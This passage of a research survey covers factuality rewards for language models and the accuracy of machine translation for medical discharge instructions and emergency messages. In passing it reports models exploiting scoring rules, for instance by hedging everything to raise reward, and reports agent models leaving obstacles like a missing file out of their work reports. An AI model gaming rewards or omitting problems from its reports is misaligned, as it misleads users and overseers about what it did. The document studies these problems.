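It also seems surprising that this reward could teach anything about long answers. If three claims in ten are right, a five-claim answer is entirely right about once in 400 attempts, and when every sampled answer gets 0, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. But the training prompts were ordinary user requests, which are probably easier than the biographies, and the reward did not penalize false claims unless the retrieved passages contradicted them. Both would have made a reward of 1 more common.

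Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the strict rule's success to grading the whole answer with no partial credit, which leaves less room to exploit the scoring. Their model's score on a test of general helpfulness barely changed (from 54.7 to 53.9), while the claim-share reward lowered it to 42.2. But the claim-share reward, as they describe it, lacks the relevance term that had fixed the same problem for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The two rewards also differ in more than the unit being graded, because one is based on contradictions and the other on support.

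A later comparison found almost no difference between the two rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, retrained several models with both and scored them on a measure that combines the share of supported claims with their number.

| Model | Original | Claim-share reward | All-or-nothing reward | Luo and colleagues' first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
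| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

The two rewards gave results within 0.7 points of each other on every model, and the choice of model mattered far more. Luo and colleagues were comparing both rewards with their own method, so they may have tuned them less carefully than the inventors did. Even so, their findings are a reason to doubt that the choice between grading whole answers and grading single claims makes much difference by itself.

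### Labelling the reasoning

Luo and colleagues' own method, calibration-aware generation, makes fine-grained corrections to the training text instead of using a fine-grained reward. They had a model write out its reasoning and an answer, checked the claims in each reasoning step, and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and removing or toning down the rest. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the factuality score from 68% to 80%.

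The model then learned through plain cross-entropy to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. The loss treats a label like any other token, but the model still learns to judge its own steps because those judgements are part of the text it has to predict. In a second stage, smaller models learned from a larger model's token probabilities, which raised Qwen3-8B's score from 69.1 to 70.6.

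The final answers of the three Qwen models became 56% to 63% shorter, but their scores on a measure that rewards supported claims still improved. Abstaining from whole questions when unsure scored much worse, at 30.2 for Qwen3-8B. Refusing a whole question discards the nineteen right claims along with the wrong one.

### Tying a fact to its tokens

With either kind of reward, GRPO still gives every token in a response the same credit. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a separate score for each fact to the tokens that state it. GPT-4o lists the facts in the model's reasoning and the tokens that express each one. A verifier compares each fact with supplied Wikipedia passages and gives it a score r from −1 (contradicted) to 1 (supported).

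The verifier can be wrong, so FARCA repeats the check without the most relevant sentence of evidence. If the score hardly changes, the verdict probably didn't rest on the evidence, and the fact gets a low reliability weight w. The advantage for the tokens of that fact is

(1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

where A is the advantage of the whole output. Suppose an output did well, with an A of 1, but its reasoning includes a reversed fact with an r of −0.8. If w is 0.7, the tokens of that fact get 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26, so training pushes them down while pushing the rest of the output up. If w is only 0.3, they get 0.46 and training still reinforces the false statement, though less than the words around it.

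Xie and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Llama, each with 3 billion parameters. FARCA beat the best earlier method by an average of 1.75 points with Qwen and 2.21 with Llama across four hallucination tests. Part of this lead may come from something other than locating facts, because FARCA also beat that method by eight points on school mathematics with Qwen, even though the mathematics problems in the training data had ordinary rewards.

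A better test spreads the verdicts over whole sentences and leaves everything else unchanged. This lowered the Qwen model's average from 25.4 to 24.4, and trusting every verdict fully lowered it by about as much. Locating the error and knowing when to doubt the checker therefore each helped a little.

The method marks facts in the reasoning but grades the final answer only as right or wrong. Every token in a marked fact gets the same credit, so if "the medicine is safe in pregnancy" is false, "medicine" is penalized as much as "safe".

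### Dropped hedges

Suppose a model is 60% sure that a rash is a side effect of a medicine. "The rash may be a side effect" is honest, but "The rash is a side effect" presents a guess as a fact. A claim checker that checks only whether the medicine causes rashes scores both sentences the same, so the model gets no reward for keeping "may". If the checker accepts every hedged claim as true, the model can maximize its reward by hedging everything.

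A guess that happens to be right is even harder to catch. If the model states it without a hedge, the evidence still supports the sentence, so an evaluator marking incorrect spans finds none. In translation, an evaluator can see "possibly" in the source, but whether a free answer needs that hedge depends on how sure the model was, which can't be looked up on the web.

A reward based on stated probabilities could score the two sentences differently. Under the Brier score, which uses squared error, the average penalty here would be 0.4 for claiming certainty and 0.24 for saying "60% likely". Applying this to ordinary prose requires someone to decide what probability "may" expresses. Kalai and colleagues note that explicit figures can sound unnatural, and that hedging or leaving out a detail ("sometime in autumn" instead of a date) can also signal doubt.

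Of the training methods above, calibration-aware generation comes closest to teaching hedges, because GPT-5 could tone down a doubtful claim instead of deleting it. The factuality scores don't show how often GPT-5 did this, or whether the trained models hedged the right claims. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries often lose their qualifiers, which suggests that hedging should be measured separately.

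### Omissions

An answer can mislead without containing a false claim. If an answer leaves out that the medicine is dangerous with alcohol but makes nineteen correct claims, it still gets a perfect score when graded by the share of its claims that are correct. It also passes the all-or-nothing rule, because it contains no contradiction.

To penalise omissions, a grader needs a list of what the answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, made such lists automatically. They sampled eight answers to each question from a base model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones that seemed important. During training, a checker marks each item on the list as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it, or missing. Two of the rewards are

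recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

With a list of twenty facts, omitting one lowers recall to 0.95 and leaves precision at 1, while reversing one lowers both to 0.95. In one version of the reward, recall counts for a third and precision for two-thirds, so an omission lowers the reward by 0.017 and a reversal lowers it by 0.05. That ratio suits a minor detail better than the warning about alcohol. The list also contains only facts that the base model stated at least once in eight attempts, so it excludes any warning that the model always leaves out.

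For an AI agent that reports on its own work, the list would have to come from a record of what happened. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. These results don't show what caused the omissions, or whether the unit of any training reward was responsible.

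Comparing the report with a second one that adds only a final sentence about March would show where the error is. Preference training on the pair would raise the probability of that sentence's first word and lower the probability of the token that ended the report without it. But whoever chooses between the reports has to know that the file was missing, so they have to read the record of the work as well as the report.

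## Medical and emergency translation

Patients leave the hospital with written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", and a professional translation often takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Machine translation takes seconds, and several groups have measured how often it makes errors that could injure someone.

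### Discharge instructions in four languages

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built only for translation. Staff at Seattle Children's Hospital had preferred it to a general language model after a small trial, partly because they feared hallucinations. The researchers took 34 sets of instructions that the hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024 and divided them into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

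Professional translators then graded the machine's version and a colleague's version of each section without knowing which was which. They counted an error as clinically impactful if they expected it to delay care, impair care or harm the patient. The table shows how many sections and how many complete sets of instructions contained such an error.

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Complete sets, AI | Complete sets, professional |
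|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Spanish results depend on whether errors are counted by section or by complete set of instructions. The machine and the professionals each had ten faulty sections, but the machine's were spread across eight sets and the professionals' across only four. That difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a patient takes home the complete set, so the percentages for sets, which are higher, are closer to the real risk.

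The professionals' error rates are surprisingly high, which suggests that the graders were strict. A single unintelligible word counted as an error if it was in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist. Other errors were clearly dangerous. A translated asthma plan omitted the instruction to take rescue medication, and a nasogastric tube, whose position parents must check before each feeding, became a "test tube". A parent would probably notice the second mistake, but couldn't tell from the translated asthma plan that a sentence was missing.

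### More favourable results in 2026

Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found no harmful errors in translations by ChatGPT-4, while Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate made five between them. The average quality scores for ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Google Translate were close (3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5). The test covered only twelve translations per tool. If ChatGPT-4 made harmful errors in 22% of its translations, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in twelve.

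In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had physicians and interpreters review 100 real instructions translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One reviewer objected to the Spanish word for "concussion" in one translation, but the team later accepted the translation. By the same reasoning as before, this result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

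In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four newer models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) translate patient leaflets into eight languages and back into English. They then measured how similar the result was to the original. Average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is identical, and scores for Haitian Creole and Tagalog were as high as those for Spanish.

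| Study | Languages | Sample | What counted as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martos and colleagues | Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Somali | 34 real instructions, 148 sections | Delayed or impaired care, or harm to the patient | 7% to 92% of sections |
| Wu and colleagues | Albanian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | 4 instructions written for the study | Danger to the patient | None for ChatGPT-4 |
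| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Spanish | 100 real instructions | Unacceptable for clinical use | None after discussion |
| Anyaegbuna and colleagues | Eight, from Spanish to Haitian Creole | 22 standard documents | Not measured | Similarity above 0.92 |

Better systems probably explain part of the improvement, but differences in how strictly reviewers graded must explain some of it too. In Seattle, 12% of the instruction sets from professional Spanish translators had an impactful error, while the Boston reviewers ended up with none for Claude. The Vietnamese results show a similar contrast. Wu and colleagues' evaluators found no harmful errors in Vietnamese translations from any tool, including Google Translate, but their texts had at most 109 words, while the Seattle texts had a median of 243.

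The similarity scores are the weakest evidence about safety. Claude scored 0.99, while professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 on the same measure. Claude is unlikely to be that much more faithful than professionals, but translating a literal translation back recovers the original wording more easily. One reversed word in a long document may hardly change such a score, as with the learned metrics discussed earlier.

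Results for older models also varied by language. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, describes a 2025 comparison by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%, and up to 6% of the sets of instructions had a potentially harmful error.

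None of these studies reports how many errors were negations, doses or units. Wu and colleagues came closest, because their evaluators rated medication instructions separately. They found dangerous errors only in abbreviations or explanations of a diagnosis, not in the medication instructions.

Small samples can easily miss rare translation errors. Raunak, Post and Menezes (2022), in *SALTED*, describe errors in numbers, physical units and dropped content as rare and unpredictable, and argue that average quality scores are insensitive to them. If a system got one dose in a thousand wrong, researchers would have to check about 3,000 doses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

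### Crisis messages and emergency calls

Open models are still bad at translating many languages spoken in disaster areas. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested four of them on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. The best model scored only 17 on a variant of BLEU when translating from English into Tigrinya. Ticona and Anastasopoulos regard any score below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss.

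They also report that models translate into English better than out of it, which would make them more useful for reading messages from affected people than for sending instructions. Average scores support this for three of the four models. But some results look wrong. The translation model NLLB scored 45 when translating into Nigerian Fulfulde but under 6 into Latin American Spanish, even though Spanish has far more training text. A mistake in the set-up seems likely.

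In a second experiment, Ticona and Anastasopoulos had the small model Llama 3.2 grade the urgency of 100 invented emergencies, each machine-translated from English into 29 languages. It graded a major gas leak as "Critical" in English, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. The translations may partly explain the differences, since the Chinese version can be read as a leak of "atmosphere". The model was also unreliable, giving a usable grade for fewer than 80% of the scenarios in 16 of the 30 languages. They say people graded the scenarios much more consistently, but they seem to have mixed up some of the percentages for people and for the model. Stronger models might do far better.

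Emergency services already use machine translation. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited a 911 centre in a US city of 900,000 people, where residents can text the centre in 55 languages. The supplier advertises that it uses Microsoft Azure for translation, but had given the centre no evaluation data. No human translator checks the messages, either at the time or afterwards.

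Two of the visitors tried to text in their native languages, and both had trouble. The system handles only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It handles Nepali only in Devanagari script, but local Nepali speakers nearly always text in Latin letters. The dispatcher sees the original message and the translation, but the sender doesn't see the translation and isn't told that a machine is involved. If the system dropped a "not" from a message, neither person would be likely to notice. Court and colleagues did not measure how often errors occur.

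### Helping people who can't read the translation

Many people who rely on machine translation at work have little help in judging its output. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 2,520 British public-service professionals. A third had used machine translation in their jobs, mostly in health and social care, and few had any training.

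Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two kinds of help on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and first decided without help whether to give each translation to a patient. Then 30 of them saw a quality estimate from a COMET model, shown as one of three ratings of how much of the meaning had survived. The other 35 saw a back-translation, in which the same system translated the Chinese text back into English.

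Quality estimation improved the physicians' decisions overall, raising their average score, which gave credit for being both right and confident, from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation hardly changed the score (7.9 to 8.6). But the quality model missed two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians had judged to carry a moderate to life-threatening risk, classifying them as consistent with the source.

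Back-translation worked much better on the dangerous sentences, as these examples show.

| Sentence | Risk of its translation | Right decisions, back-translation | Right decisions, quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take doxycycline 100 mg twice a day and Keflex 500 mg four times a day | High | 94% | 53% |
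| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Take Norco for pain, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation works well for catching an error like the missing "not" in version (a) of the dosage sentence. The physician would read "Most patients should take more than 5 mg per day" and see the problem at once. Back-translation can also mislead, because the return translation may add a new error or correct one that remains in the version the patient reads.

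Back-translation's advantage may come partly from making physicians more cautious. Physicians who saw back-translations were better at rejecting bad translations, while those who saw quality estimates were better at accepting good ones. Mehandru and colleagues had chosen difficult sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. In everyday use, where most translations are acceptable, extra caution would lead physicians to reject many more good ones.

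*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) made the comparison more systematic. A language model writes questions about the source sentence, answers them once from the source and once from the back-translation, and compares the answers. In a test on biomedical translations, decisions based on this method agreed with those based on professional translators' error marks 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best established metric.

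That result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the translations were acceptable and a method could score well while missing most of the bad ones. The researchers also tried a rule that rejected a translation only when at least about five answers differed. It agreed with the professionals 74.2% of the time, though it must have accepted nearly everything, since the model wrote only 3.4 questions per passage on average.

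Scoring the answers can also hide a reversal. When asked how much most patients should take, the model might answer "no more than 5 mg" from the source and "more than 5 mg" from the back-translation of version (a). The two answers share four words, so their word-overlap F1 is 0.89. A person comparing them side by side would easily spot the difference.

Showing people the answers seems to help them judge a translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour. Tables of questions and answers improved their decisions most, and back-translations and written explanations also helped. Highlighting the errors xCOMET found made no significant difference. Marked spans are useful for training a model, but a reader who knows no Spanish can learn from them only that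 something is wrong with a certain Spanish word.

### Detectors and false alarms

In the study by Mehandru and colleagues, physicians said they most wanted to be told plainly whether a translation was correct, with the errors located and sorted into medically useful categories. Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Perspectives on Black-Box Critical Error Detection for Machine Translation*, also favour yes-or-no labels, because a continuous quality score is hard to interpret when someone has to decide which translations need a human check. Critical error detectors produce such labels, and *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) examines whether models small enough to run on a user's own device can detect these errors.

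Chopra and colleagues' fine-tuned detector scored only 0.51 on the 2021 WMT data but 0.92 on the 2022 data. Critical errors made up 5.5% of the 2022 test sentences (951 of 17,280). A good translation system may make far fewer, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of the same detector's warnings will be false alarms.

Suppose that 1% of sentences have a critical error, and that a detector catches 90% of these errors but also wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences. Out of 10,000 sentences, 100 have an error. The detector flags 90 of these and 495 of the 9,900 correct sentences, so 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are correct. The same detector performs as follows at other error rates.

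| Sentences with a critical error | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 8% | 61% |
| 5.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The first row is realistic for an older system, since a 2019 study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found a risk of significant harm in 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish. As translation improves, a larger share of warnings will be false, even if the detector works just as well.

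A detector can save reviewers a great deal of work even if most of the sentences it flags are translated correctly. A reviewer who checks only the 585 flagged sentences reads 6% of the text and finds 90% of the errors. For a 40-sentence leaflet, this would cut the chance of at least one critical error from 33% to about 4%, if errors were independent and the reviewer corrected every flagged error.

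The warnings would be a poor basis for automatically rejecting translations. With a 5% false-alarm rate per sentence, 87% of perfectly translated 40-sentence leaflets would get at least one warning, and a hospital that withheld every flagged leaflet would withhold all of these. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully if six out of seven warnings are false.

### Choosing what to review by probability and harm

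A hospital with limited time for review should spend it where an error is likely enough, and harmful enough, to justify the work. It should have someone check a sentence if

probability of a critical error × harm if it occurs > cost of the check

Suppose a check counts as a loss of 1 point, and clinicians have scored the possible harm on the same scale. These invented figures are for four sentences in one leaflet, with quality estimated on a scale from 0 to 100.

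| Sentence | Estimated quality | Probability of critical error | Harm | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily dose limit | 95 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| When to return to hospital | 88 | 1% | 300 | 3 |
| Where to park | 70 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Closing good wishes | 60 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

The leaflet's average quality is 78, so a hospital that released every leaflet averaging at least 75 would send it out unread. If the hospital checked each sentence that scored below 80, the reviewer would read the parking directions and the good wishes, which would remove only 0.35 of the 8.35 points of expected harm. If it chose sentences by weighting the probability of error by harm, the reviewer would read the dose limit and the advice on returning to hospital, which would remove 8 points for the same amount of work.

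The rule also shows when a detector is worth consulting. In the example with a 1% error rate, the probability of an error is about 15% after a warning and 0.1% without one. If a check counts as 1 point of harm, a dose limit with a harm of 1,000 needs checking even without a warning, and parking directions with a harm of 5 don't need it even after a warning. The detector's result changes the decision only for sentences with a harm between about 6.5 and 940.

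The penalty for a check includes the harm from delay. If waiting for a reviewer means that a patient goes home with instructions only in English, 1 point may be too low. At 4 points, only the dose limit would qualify for a check. This is a realistic worry. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which just 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it.

The probabilities are the hardest figures to estimate, because a detector may miss one kind of error, such as a wrong unit, nearly every time. For sentences where a mistranslation could do the most harm, it would be safer to require a check regardless of the detector's result. As Martos and colleagues explain, section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act similarly requires human review of machine-translated medical documents when accuracy is essential, however good the translation appears. Estimating the harm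 takes medical knowledge but no knowledge of the patient's language, so the physician who writes the instructions could mark the dangerous sentences before translation.
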